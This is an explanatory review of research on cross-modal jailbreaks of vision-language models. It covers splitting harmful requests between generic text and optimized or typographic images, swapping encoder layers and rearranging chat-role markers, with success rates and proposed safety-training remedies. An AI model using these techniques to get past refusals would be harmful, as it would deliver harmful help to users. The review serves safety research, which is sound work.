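# Erfan Shayegani's argument that text-only safety alignment leaves cross-modal gaps

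## What does Shayegani claim, and why might safety learned in text not reach images?

Erfan Shayegani, a doctoral researcher in computer science at the University of California, Riverside, argues that a language model trained on text to refuse harmful requests does not stay safe once it can also take in images. The model may answer a request it would refuse in writing if part or all of that request is presented as a picture.

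Shayegani's claim is about vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Developers usually build one around an existing language model, often one that has already had safety training. This training uses either supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals or rewards for answers that people prefer. Shayegani argues that when all the training examples are text, the model is left with a cross-modal gap, meaning that it refuses some harmful requests in text but answers them when part or all of the request comes in another modality.

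Shayegani developed the idea with his advisers, Yue Dong and Nael Abu-Ghazaleh, in a paper presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024, in which they got two open vision-language models to give harmful answers. His homepage lists talks that year at Cohere For AI, the SuperAGI Leap Summit and McGill University, and a three-hour tutorial at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Danelski (2026) summed up the finding in much the same way on the university's news site two years later, in *AI consortium names UCR doctoral student as a 'rising star'*, explaining that the harmful content goes into the image while the text stays benign. By then Shayegani was a fourth-year student and an intern at Apple, and the engineering consortium MLCommons had picked him as one of 39 "rising stars".

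### How a vision-language model is put together

The open vision-language models of 2023, such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into embeddings, which are vectors that represent text or images. A projection layer converts those vectors into a form that the language backbone can process alongside the vectors for words. The language backbone is the original language model, which processes both kinds of input and generates the answer. *Layer-wise Alignment* (2024), by Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, describes these parts in LLaVA-1.5. The encoder is a 24-layer version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and the backbone is Vicuna, a 32-layer model with seven billion parameters. Engineers call the step that connects the encoder to the backbone "fusion". A projection layer is its simplest form, and some models use more complex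 methods.

Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2024), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, write the arrangement as a function. In slightly simplified notation:

Y = f(H_image, H_text)

H_image = W · I(x_image)

H_text = T(x_text)

The vision encoder I processes the picture, x_image, and the projection layer W, here a matrix, multiplies the encoder's output to produce the vectors H_image. T turns the user's words, x_text, into the embeddings H_text. Both sets of vectors lie in one shared space and go to the language backbone f, which produces the answer Y.

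When developers assemble such a model, they train W and often the weights inside f. They usually freeze I, leaving its weights as its makers released them.

The language model f receives the vectors H_image, not the picture itself. Shayegani points out on a tutorial slide that if two pictures produce the same vectors, the model interprets them in the same way. So unless the developers put filters around the model, any safe handling of images must come from how f processes H_image, and f learned to refuse before it received any image vectors.

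### The coverage argument

The slides for the ACL tutorial of August 2024 contain the fullest statement of the argument, in three steps.

Adding a modality enlarges the space of possible inputs, and Shayegani writes that the harmful regions of that space grow with it. The backbone, which used to receive only vectors for words, now receives vectors for images too. If a user asks how to make the objects in a photograph, the request is innocent when the photograph shows a bookshelf but harmful when it shows a bomb, even though the text is the same. Harm can therefore depend on the combination of text and image, and there are a great many possible combinations.

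Safety training, meanwhile, stays where it was. Its datasets contain text, and it changes only the language model.

Shayegani concludes that the harmful region grows while the region safety training covers stays the same size. This leaves part of the harmful region uncovered, and an attacker can look for inputs there.

An earlier survey by Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), compares safety training to a gate across the path that text takes, and image attacks to a leap over the gate. It also cites a conjecture by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that images give an attacker more freedom because pixel values vary more or less continuously, while text comes in discrete tokens, so an attacker can adjust a picture much more finely than a sentence.

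The claim that images enlarge the input space is close to true by definition, and the account of safety training seems a fair description of the open models of 2023. The claim that safety coverage doesn't grow when images are added is harder to establish, because it doesn't follow from the other two. Models refuse many harmful sentences that appeared in no training example, because refusal generalizes from the examples. Only experiments can settle whether it also generalizes from text to images.

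The formula gives some reason to expect either result. Refusals might carry over to images, because image vectors pass through the same f that learned to refuse, after a projection layer meant to make them usable alongside word vectors. But the projected image vectors might only loosely resemble word vectors. In CLIP's own space, image and text vectors sit well apart, a separation researchers call the modality gap. Shayegani and colleagues cite this gap for a different purpose, to explain why images they had optimized to match a piece of text rarely worked as attacks. The gap is at most suggestive here, since the projection layer stands between CLIP and the backbone.

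### Mismatched generalization

Shayegani's slides tie the argument to an older one about text. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave two reasons why jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals, still work on safety-trained language models. The first is that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for safety. The second, which matters more here, is what they called mismatched generalization. A model learns its general abilities from a huge and varied body of text and its refusals from a much smaller one. It can therefore handle some inputs that are unlike anything in its safety training, and it responds to them competently but without caution.

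Wei and colleagues' clearest example is Base64, a code that rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. They put 32 harmful requests to several models. When the requests were in plain English, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer 3% of the time and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 never did. When the researchers encoded the requests and asked for the answers in Base64 as well, the rates rose to 34% and 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 3%, apparently because it lacked the ability to handle Base64 that made the other two vulnerable, and 91% of its responses were unclear. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not fix this vulnerability by themselves, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called safety-capability parity.

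Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2024), in their *Jailbreak in pieces* slides for ICLR, describe the safety alignment of language models as too simple to generalize. They give other languages and encodings as earlier cases, citing Wei and colleagues, and include an entry for abilities that nobody has discovered yet. The argument extends naturally to images because a new modality adds to a model's abilities. On the next slide, they write that the safety alignment of multimodal models "needs to be 'Cross-Modal'". The ACL slides list vision alongside languages and encodings.

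The parallel is useful, but looser than the list makes it look. GPT-4 presumably learned Base64 from the same text that gave it its other abilities. The language backbone of a 2023 vision-language model was originally trained without image vectors, and the ability to use them came from CLIP and the later stage that connected CLIP to the backbone. Wei and colleagues define mismatched generalization for inputs within the scope of the pretraining corpus, so images fit the definition only if the training of the whole assembled system counts as pretraining. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey by another group, applies the idea to multimodal models without discussing this difference.

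When only the request was in Base64 and the answer was in plain text, the attack's success rate fell to 9% on GPT-4 and to zero on Claude. This is arguably the closer comparison to images, because a vision-language model also reads an unfamiliar kind of input and replies in ordinary words. An input unlike the safety examples does not automatically get past the refusals, so Shayegani's argument about images needs evidence from images.

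Researchers still treat mismatched generalization as a working hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses it to motivate attacks that combine several techniques, each of which the model can resist on its own.

### How strong is the claim?

Shayegani may be claiming only that models still had gaps after their text-based safety training or, more strongly, that no training on text alone could close those gaps.

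Most of what he has written supports only the weak reading. The 2023 survey by Shayegani and colleagues describes "existing" text-only alignment techniques as insufficient for multimodal models, which leaves room for better text-only ones. *Jailbreak in Pieces* states that "alignment must be thought of in terms of the full model", which sets a standard for the finished system but does not specify what data would meet it. The passage closest to the strong reading is in an appendix on defences, which calls it essential to assemble a large multimodal dataset for safety training.

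If Shayegani ever held the strong view, he does not seem to have held it for long. In June 2024, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024), proposed a text-only remedy, textual unlearning. The announcement of his July talk, McGill NLP's *Cross-Modality Safety Alignment in Multi-Modal LLMs*, mentions unlearning as a potential approach. In August he told the ACL audience on a slide that "Cross-Modality Safety Alignment is Needed!" Given the order of events, the phrase most likely names a goal, refusals that hold in every modality, and leaves open whether the training data must include images. (Danelski uses the same phrase for the vulnerability itself, which can confuse a reader who comes to the papers from the news article.)

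The coverage argument behind the strong reading also rules out too much. If uncovered regions made all text-only training fail, they would also make training on any finite collection of images and text fail. Chakraborty and colleagues make nearly this point against image-text datasets. Each added modality, such as audio or video, expands the input space again, and attackers can spread a harmful request across modalities in more ways than anyone can collect examples of. Any successful method therefore has to generalize well beyond its training data.

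*Jailbreak in Pieces* also leaves open whether aligning each modality separately would be enough. Suppose a model learned to refuse harmful text and, independently, harmful pictures. The request about the objects in a photograph contains no harmful text, and a photograph of a bomb has innocent uses, such as in a history lesson. A model that assessed the text and the picture separately would therefore have to refuse the history teacher or help the bomb-maker. Shayegani and colleagues suggest that split requests might escape this kind of alignment, but they do not test it. They are also not confident that aligning the model as a whole would work, because the input space is so large.

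### Training inputs and trained weights

Shayegani says that safety training "remains in the textual domain" and touches only the language model. This describes two separate choices. The first is whether the training examples contain only text or also images. The second is whether training changes the weights of only the language backbone or also those of the vision encoder and projection layer. For example, a developer can add images to the training examples and still leave the encoder unchanged.

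Two later papers from the Riverside group extend the coverage argument beyond the choice of modality. Bachu and colleagues feed the backbone image vectors from a different encoder layer than the one used in training, and argue that safety training doesn't cover those vectors either. Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, repeat that adding modalities to a language model can bypass its safety alignment, and argue that moving the image to an unusual place in the prompt also takes the model outside its training conditions. Each paper proposes a training method to fix the problem.

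| Method | Inputs used in training | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Textual unlearning, Chakraborty and colleagues | Text only | Language backbone |
| Multimodal unlearning and multimodal supervised fine-tuning, Chakraborty and colleagues | Text with images | Language backbone |
| Layer-wise reinforcement learning, Bachu and colleagues | Harmful text with harmless images | Language backbone |
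| Adversarial training on rearranged prompts, Shayegani and colleagues | Text, with and without images | Small adapters added to the language backbone |

Training on text alone cannot change the vision encoder or the projection layer, because the model uses neither when there is no image. The table has no row for training with images that also updates one of those two parts. Comparing the four rows can therefore help show whether images are worth including in the training data, but it cannot show whether the vision encoder needs its own safety training.

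## What have Shayegani's own experiments shown?

Shayegani's main evidence comes from *Jailbreak in Pieces*, in which Shayegani and colleagues split each harmful request between text and a picture. The text was a generic request about the objects in the picture, and the picture supplied the harmful subject.

A company can screen uploaded pictures for weapons or nudity, so the researchers also hid what their pictures showed. They started from random noise, a blank background or an ordinary picture and adjusted the pixels until CLIP gave the image nearly the same embedding as a picture of the harmful subject. A person would not recognise the subject in the result. The language backbone, which never receives the pixels, responds much as if the user had uploaded the harmful picture. In one harmless test, the researchers gave LLaVA a swirl of colours matched to a picture of a cyclist. LLaVA described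 a cyclist on a mountain road and answered questions about his backpack and helmet.

This method requires access only to the vision encoder. Other groups' image attacks at the time worked backwards from a desired answer through the whole model to the pixels, which requires the weights of every part. Open models commonly used CLIP unchanged as their vision encoder, so an attacker could prepare an image without access to the language model. The same image also worked with many different text requests.

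The attack was unreliable when the researchers did not know which encoder a model used. They tried it on Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard, chatbots that blocked openly harmful pictures. The altered images were not blocked, but the chatbots misread them, in one case as a glazed donut on a table. Both chatbots also filtered their answers.

### The main results

Shayegani and colleagues tested LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2, another open vision-language model, on eight categories of harm, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. They made eight images and wrote two text prompts for each category, and ran every combination 25 times on each model, or 6,400 queries in total. They used four kinds of image, each made to match the embedding of a different kind of target.

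| Target for the image | Success on LLaVA | Success on LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| A written phrase, embedded by CLIP's text encoder | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| A typographic image of the harmful words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| A picture of the harmful subject | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| A picture containing both words and subject | 87.0% | 63.3% |

The three image-based targets worked in every category, with success rates of at least 71% on LLaVA and 46% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. Three raters judged the answers and agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. An answer counted as a success only if it supplied what the prompt asked for, so describing the dangerous object was not enough. A full answer counted even if it came with a warning. According to the main text, the raters were volunteers who had not seen the inputs, but according to an appendix, Shayegani and co-authors did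 all the labelling themselves because the material was so unpleasant. If the appendix is right, the ratings may not have been blind.

Most of the study's 6,400 queries are repetitions, and there were only 16 text prompts, so the study is narrower than it looks. The percentages are good evidence that these particular combinations worked reliably, but weaker evidence about harmful requests in general. The researchers also tested 12 prompts about drugs and weapons, adapted from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The results were similar. For drugs, the average success rate was 87.6% on LLaVA and 68.0% on LLaMA-Adapter V2.

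Both models are old and small, dating from 2023 and having language backbones of 13 billion and 7 billion parameters respectively. Shayegani and colleagues attribute the lower figures for LLaMA-Adapter V2 to its poorer understanding of images, so the figures probably don't mean that it was safer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's apparent immunity to requests in Base64 is a similar case.

### Why matching an image to text failed

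In the top row, where the success rate was under 1%, the user's text was as generic as in the other rows, and the harmful subject still had to come through an image. Text was used only as the target, so the rate doesn't measure how well the models refuse harmful text.

The probable cause is CLIP's modality gap. A picture of a dog is closer to the word "dog" than to the word "car", but it lies in a different region of the embedding space from both words. So when the researchers optimize an image to match a text embedding, its embedding ends up far from those of real pictures. Shayegani and colleagues speculate that the model cannot interpret such an image. If they are right, the attack failed because the models did not recognize the harmful subject and therefore had nothing to refuse.

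### Was it the image or the indirect wording?

Unlike a plain written request, the attack puts the subject in a picture and leaves its name out of the text. If a model's refusals depend heavily on alarming words, leaving those words out might be enough to prevent a refusal, even without a picture.

A text-only control could have distinguished between the two explanations, for example by naming the subject in one sentence and making the generic request in another. The paper and its appendices contain no such control, and they don't report how often LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2 refused the plain written requests. Two diagrams show a refusal next to a successful attack, but only as illustrations.

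In the appendices, Shayegani and colleagues report that the attack also worked reliably with the original, unaltered pictures, though they give no success rates. It is therefore unlikely that the attack depended on some peculiar effect of the altered pixels. The attack also worked with typographic images of abstract phrases such as "identity theft", which the researchers could not successfully hide in an innocent-looking image. They think the hiding failed because CLIP learned mostly from pictures of physical things.

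The AdvBench test is harder to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that some of its prompts remained openly malicious after they had removed the noun, and LLaVA complied with these in more than 80% of attempts. The image may have done more than conceal a word. But LLaVA's refusals may also have been weak to begin with, in which case there was less safety training to get around than the paper's framing implies.

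The closest thing to the missing control is in the appendix of a later paper, *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, where Shayegani and colleagues tried several known text attacks on newer vision-language models without images. One of them, payload splitting, breaks a harmful request into fragments and asks the model to put them together. It raised the rate of harmful answers from 27% to 82% on LLaVA-1.5, from 1% to 77% on Qwen2-VL and from 6% to 52% on Phi-3.5-vision, according to Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. Fragmenting a request is not the same as leaving its subject unnamed, and these are different models, but the increases are large enough that indirect wording could plausibly account for much of the success of *Jailbreak in Pieces*. The 2024 paper establishes that two models answered harmful requests when part of the request came in an image, but how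 much the image itself contributed remains unclear.

### Image features from unfamiliar layers

Two follow-up papers kept the whole harmful request in the text and changed something else about the input. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025, Bachu and colleagues changed the image features. LLaVA-1.5 normally uses the output of its image encoder's second-to-last layer, but engineers sometimes use an earlier layer to save time or combine several layers to improve performance. The researchers tested whether the model would still refuse harmful requests after such a change.

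Bachu and colleagues paired harmful written requests with harmless pictures, such as a city skyline or a television. When given features from some other layers of the image encoder, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision gave harmful answers to requests they had refused in normal use. The researchers attribute this to the fact that the language backbone was not trained on these features.

To fix this, they retrained the backbone of LLaVA-1.5 by reinforcement learning while it received features from the layer in question. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, scored the answers. Averaged over the encoder's layers, the attack success rate fell from 64.6% to 38.0% on a set of 100 picture-and-text pairs, and from 50.6% to 10.5% on harmful requests held out from training. On a third set, which paired AdvBench requests with everyday photographs, it fell from 62.7% to 42.4%.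 Supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate on the 100 pairs only to 55.1%. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures barely changed.

These rates come from Llama Guard. For the first eight layers of the original model, it marked 75% of the answers to the 100 pairs as harmful, while human raters marked 30%. Features from early layers sometimes produce incoherent answers, which may explain part of the difference. The raters did confirm the overall improvement, from 50% to 17%. The tables also average over groups of layers without listing the normal layer separately, so we can't tell from the averages alone how much harm came from changing layers and how much was there already. The method treats one layer at a time, and Bachu and colleagues leave a remedy for all layers at once to future work.

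### Rearranged prompts

*Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, which Shayegani and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, concerns the format of the prompt. Before a chat model receives a message, software adds markers that show where the user's and assistant's turns begin and where the image belongs. The researchers moved the image marker, swapped the user and assistant markers, or did both, without changing the wording of the harmful request. After a swap, the model writes its reply in the role of the user.

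The main experiments tested three models in eight arrangements, which combined four image options, including no image, with normal or swapped roles. The researchers then trained the models in all eight arrangements to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. The table shows the share of harmful answers to 520 AdvBench requests before and after this adversarial training, as classified by Llama Guard. The picture in these runs showed firearms.

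| Arrangement | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-1.5 | Phi-3.5-vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image, normal roles | 1% → 0% | 27% → 4% | 6% → 7% |
| No image, swapped roles | 8% → 0% | 66% → 2% | 61% → 5% |
| Image in its usual place, normal roles | 6% → 0% | 59% → 5% | 1% → 3% |
| Image at the start of the answer, normal roles | 32% → 0% | 67% → 5% | 51% → 2% |
| Image at the start of the answer, swapped roles | 32% → 0% | 72% → 7% | 58% → 4% |

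The rate fell from 21.3% to zero on Qwen2-VL, from 75.0% to 2.6% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 47.4% to 2.3% on Phi-3.5-vision, averaged over two ways of judging the answers and every arrangement except the plain text prompt. Results on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, were similar. The training had modest drawbacks. LLaVA-1.5 refused 5% of harmless text requests afterwards, up from 2%, and its accuracy on questions about pictures dropped by about five percentage points.

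The content of the picture made little difference. When Shayegani and colleagues replaced the firearms with flowers, the average before training stayed within a point on Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision and fell by about seven points on LLaVA-1.5. This doesn't contradict *Jailbreak in Pieces*, where only the picture showed what the user was asking about, because here the text contained the whole request.

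The researchers also looked for a mechanism inside the language backbone. Earlier work had found that refusal corresponds roughly to a direction in a model's internal activations, which one can estimate by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Rearranging the prompt moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones, and several well-known text attacks have the same effect. This suggests that the models fail in a similar way whether or not an image is involved. The evidence is somewhat circular, though, because the researchers measured the shift only on requests that the models had failed to refuse.

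Rearranging the prompt has limited use as a practical attack. Shayegani and colleagues point out that users of deployed systems usually can't change these markers, because the company's software adds them out of sight. Anyone running an open model can change them. Likewise, whoever builds or runs the model chooses the encoder layer. The attack in *Jailbreak in Pieces* requires less of the attacker, who only needs to upload a picture to a model with a known encoder.

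### Modality or unfamiliar input?

Neither follow-up demonstrates a cross-modal gap in the strict sense, since no part of the harmful request moved into the image. The rearrangement experiment does, however, directly test whether adding an image weakens refusals. The first and third rows of the table differ only in whether a picture appears in its usual place. On LLaVA-1.5, the picture raised the share of harmful answers from 27% to 59%, and a picture of flowers raised it to 52%. LLaVA-1.5's training on images had included many pictures in that position, so the input was not unusual. The most likely explanation is that its refusals, learned mainly from text, carried over only partly to inputs with images. This is good support for Shayegani's claim about text-only safety training, and it doesn't depend on indirect wording.

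Of the other two models, Qwen2-VL's rate rose by only about five points, and Phi-3.5-vision gave fewer harmful answers with the image than without it. But swapping the roles in a prompt with no image raised Phi-3.5-vision's rate from 6% to 61%. Evidently a refusal can fail to carry over from one text format to another, so images are at most one case of a wider problem. Shayegani and colleagues describe this wider problem on their conference slides, where they say that safety training uses a fixed prompt format and that models should learn to decide "based on content, not structure".

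The evidence suggests that safety training carries over partly, rather than not at all, to forms of input it did not cover. Qwen2-VL still refused more than 90% of the AdvBench requests after the roles were swapped, so its refusals generalized to some extent. The tests of the two remedies do not show how far new refusals would generalize, because Bachu and colleagues tested each layer after training on that layer, and Shayegani and colleagues trained and tested on all eight arrangements. A stricter test would have left some arrangements out of the training.

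## Do other groups find the same gap, and does it persist in newer models?

Several groups attacked vision-language models through images in 2023, around the same time as Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh. Two of them kept the harmful request in the text and used the picture only to weaken the model's refusals. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) altered an image to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce 66 insulting sentences. They found that the same image also made the model comply with quite different kinds of harmful requests. On requests about violence and crime, the share of harmful answers rose from 50% with an ordinary picture to at least 80% with an altered one.

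Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, also examined why images worked better than text. With altered images they got MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter to output offensive phrases in every attempt, while the best text attacks of the time succeeded at most 8% of the time on the language model Vicuna. But the better of the two text attacks also found a solution in only 11% of test cases where the researchers already knew one existed, so its failures were weak evidence that text refusals were robust. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that stronger text attacks would work too, and Qi and colleagues cite a paper by Andy Zou and others, published soon afterwards, that produced such attacks.

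Attacks of this kind are weak evidence for Shayegani's claim, since they may succeed because pixels are easy to optimize, regardless of what the safety training covered. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) instead uses images that show the request as readable text. This requires no optimization and no access to the model's weights, so it is a more direct test of whether refusals carry over to images.

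### Typographic images and newer models

In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) tried typographic attacks on four newer models: Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Z.ai's GLM-4.5V and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers work at Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products. They first gave each model harmful requests in plain text, which almost never got a harmful answer, and then gave it the requests in three typographic forms.

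On requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, FigStep succeeded 75% of the time on the Llama 4 models, and a more elaborate version succeeded 89% of the time. On general harmful requests, the same two attacks succeeded 9% and 41% of the time. GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V were much more resistant, with success rates peaking at 17% to 24% even on the weapons requests. The paper's headline result, a jump in success rate from almost zero with text to more than 75% with images, therefore applies only to two closely related models and one kind of request. The paper also claims that the more elaborate attack succeeded on more than 70% of weapons requests "across all models", but the results for GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V contradict this.

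The numbers are also probably high because Kumar and colleagues left out types of test that rarely worked on their target models, which makes the results closer to a worst case than to an average. They also used only one language model, GPT-4.1, to judge the answers. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) reports poor agreement between two automatic judges and human raters, with a kappa of 0.20 to 0.30, or 0.45 to 0.55 when the judges also had reference answers. A difference as large as the one on Llama 4 would likely remain with a better judge, but smaller ones might not.

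*Beyond Text* includes the plain-text comparison that *Jailbreak in Pieces* lacked. But it doesn't separate the effect of the picture from that of the indirect wording, because the typographic versions also change how the request is phrased. A control with equally indirect text would help. Promptfoo, which sells AI testing software, summarizes a paper with a similar control, in which coded requests succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5 about four times as often in visual form as in text.

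### When the picture and the text are both harmless

A user might upload a photo of two cleaning products, one containing bleach and the other ammonia, and ask how to mix them for a dirty bathroom. The photo and the question are each harmless, but the mixture gives off toxic gas. A safe model would warn the user, who may not know this.

In a typographic attack, someone puts a harmful request in a picture to get it past the model's refusals, but the user with the cleaning products isn't hiding anything. The danger is clear only from the picture and the question together, so a bad answer may reflect poor understanding more than missing refusals.

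In *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) wrote 167 cases of this type, tested 15 models on them, and had people judge the answers. Thirteen models answered safely less than half the time, and the best, GPT-4V, answered safely 53% of the time.

Earlier tests mostly missed this problem. *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of them used text that was harmful by itself, so a model could refuse without considering the picture. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about models that rely on cues from only one modality, and pairs its test cases with text-only versions.

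The largest of these tests comes from Apple. For *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) collected 8,187 pairs of real photographs and written queries. Human annotators labelled the picture, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe, and the researchers asked 17 models to classify the combination. They report detailed results for five models. Accuracy was about 90% when the picture and the text were each unsafe, but only 20% to 55% when both were safe and the combination was unsafe. Random guessing among three labels would score 33%. In 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had classified both the picture and the text correctly when given each separately. The models' labels for the combination also matched their labels for the text more closely than their labels for the picture.

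Newer models did better. When the researchers counted borderline pairs as safe, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 classified 82% of all pairs correctly, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 94% for people. The 82% is a modest result, since a model that called every pair safe would score 67%.

Classifying a request correctly is also different from refusing it. When Gemini 1.5 was told to be harmless, it refused 91% of the unsafe pairs but also 62% of the borderline ones, which it should have answered. When it was told to be helpful, it refused 54% of the unsafe pairs and 10% of the borderline ones. The instructions changed how cautious the model was overall but didn't make it much better at telling unsafe pairs from borderline ones.

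In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 659 harmful requests from this collection, all with harmless pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 94% of them and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused fewer than 60%. When the same requests asked for a location in the picture instead of an answer in words, the refusal rates dropped to 74% and 8%. The paper has no text-only versions of the requests, so it doesn't measure the cross-modal gap, but it does show that refusals in two commercial models from 2026 still depend heavily on the form of the task.

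### Coverage, erosion or recognition?

Shayegani attributes the gap to safety training that contained no examples like the inputs that get through. The 2026 paper on locations in pictures offers some experimental support. When Shayegani and colleagues retrained the language backbone of Qwen3-VL-8B with refusal examples only for questions answered in words, the model refused 2% of the harmful requests for a location, down from 10% before retraining. When they used refusal examples only for requests for a location, it refused 94% of those requests and 96% of the harmful questions answered in words.

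The safety data worked where it covered the form of the request, but it also generalized in only one direction, which the coverage argument doesn't predict. One possible reason is that the ordinary location tasks in the training mix made the model more likely to comply. All of these requests came with pictures, so the experiment supports the general idea of coverage more than the specific claim about images.

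A second explanation is that visual training weakens the underlying language model's tendency to refuse unsafe requests. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, tested this by giving the same text-only requests to vision-language models and to the language models they were built on. After visual training, the share of AdvBench requests that the models did not refuse rose from 3% to 6% for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 and from 0% to 19% for MiniGPT-v2. On another set of unsafe questions, it rose from 9.5% to 26.5% for the smaller LLaVA-1.5.

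Part of the cause was harmful material in the training data. Llama Guard flagged 247 samples in LLaVA's, but when the researchers removed them and retrained the model, the 26.5% fell only to 22.5%. Ordinary visual training apparently weakens refusals too. (The level itself depends a lot on the set-up. The prompt-rearrangement experiments gave a much higher rate for LLaVA-1.5 on plain AdvBench requests, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies.)

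Erosion can explain why a finished model refuses less than its backbone did, but it doesn't as easily explain why the finished model would refuse a request in text and answer the same request when it appears in a picture.

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) address that difference with the third explanation. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, they propose that the backbone's refusal mechanism is still intact but image representations fail to trigger it. They collected 20,531 pictures of things like guns, gore and alcohol, and generated a caption for each. They then gave models either the caption or the picture and asked them to describe the harmful content. The table shows how often the models refused in the gun category.

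| Model | Caption, language backbone alone | Caption, finished model | Picture, finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 52% | 52% | 2% |
| InstructBLIP | 39% | 39% | 1% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86% | 87% | 6% |

Across all seven categories, visual training changed the refusal rate for captions by less than three percentage points, while the rate for pictures never exceeded 6%. This makes it unlikely that the gap arose mainly because visual training eroded the models' refusals. Qi and colleagues note that InstructBLIP's developers left its backbone frozen, so visual training could not have eroded its refusals, yet it still has the gap.

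The test's standard of safety is odd, though, because a model that declines to describe a photograph of a cigarette is not obviously safer than one that describes it. The results are better evidence of whether text and pictures trigger the same refusals than of how much harm the models would do.

To find the mechanism, Xu and colleagues looked for the layers of the backbone where words of apology gained the most probability. Blocking information from the harmful words at those layers reduced refusals more than blocking it elsewhere. At the same layers, the representations of a picture and its caption were less similar than CLIP's own embeddings of the pair. Adding the caption's average representation to the picture's increased refusals, most of all when done at those layers. Some increase is expected, since this effectively gives the model the caption, so the dependence on particular layers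 is more informative than the increase itself.

They also trained a model to represent pictures more like their captions, without any examples of refusing harmful pictures. It refused 9% to 31% of the harmful pictures, depending on the category, compared with 2% or less for LLaVA-1.6, which has the same backbone. The backbone on its own refused 12% to 52% of the captions. So a good part of the text refusals carried over to pictures once the representations were closer.

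This third explanation may describe how missing coverage works inside the model, so the two are compatible, but they imply different fixes. If the main problem is recognition, matching pictures to text better should increase refusals without new safety data. If it is missing coverage, the model should need examples of refusals with images even when it represents the pictures well.

For a cleaner experiment, researchers would build two vision-language models from the same safety-trained backbone, freezing the backbone during visual training in only one. They would give both models the same requests as plain text, indirect text, typographic images and photographs, and check that the models understood the pictures. The difference between the two models on plain text would measure how much visual training eroded the safety training. Any gap between text and pictures in the frozen model would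 have another cause. To help separate recognition from coverage, researchers could then improve the matching in one copy of the frozen model and train another copy on refusal examples with images.

### Closer matching carries weaknesses over too

If pictures escape refusals because the backbone represents them differently from text, matching the two more closely could extend safety to pictures. *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that closer matching also has a drawback, using speech instead of pictures. The paper studies "omni-models", which accept several modalities and were trained on them together.

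Their argument starts with a bound. Take the model's internal representations of a set of requests in spoken form, P_audio, and in written form, P_text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The bound is:

If KL(P_audio ‖ P_text) ≤ δ, then |Pr_audio(unsafe answer) − Pr_text(unsafe answer)| ≤ √(δ/2)

With δ = 0.02, for instance, the two probabilities can differ by at most ten percentage points, so a written attack that works 80% of the time would have to work at least 70% of the time when spoken. When δ is 2 or more, the bound allows any difference between them.

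Chen and colleagues converted known text attacks into speech and tried them on five models, including Qwen3-Omni and the audio version of GPT-4o. They scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. On one standard set of 100 requests, the most effective spoken attack averaged 0.72, compared with 0.82 for its written version and 0.62 for the best attacks designed for audio. Attacks tended to transfer better from text to speech where the representations of the two were closer.

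However, the bound applies to refusals as much as to attacks. Plain harmful requests scored only 0.05 in speech and 0.04 in writing. This partly justifies the hope that safety carries over, since a closely matched modality should be about as safe as text. But it should also inherit every weakness in the text refusals, so attackers can start from years of work on text attacks.

Even for speech, the match is incomplete. When Kumar and colleagues had a synthetic voice read out weapons requests, GPT-4o's audio version gave harmful answers to 25% of them. Adding an echo raised that to 74%. Pictures are likely to be even harder to match, because the bound only covers inputs with the same content. A spoken sentence has an exact written equivalent, but a photograph can be described in many ways.

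### Models trained on several modalities from the start

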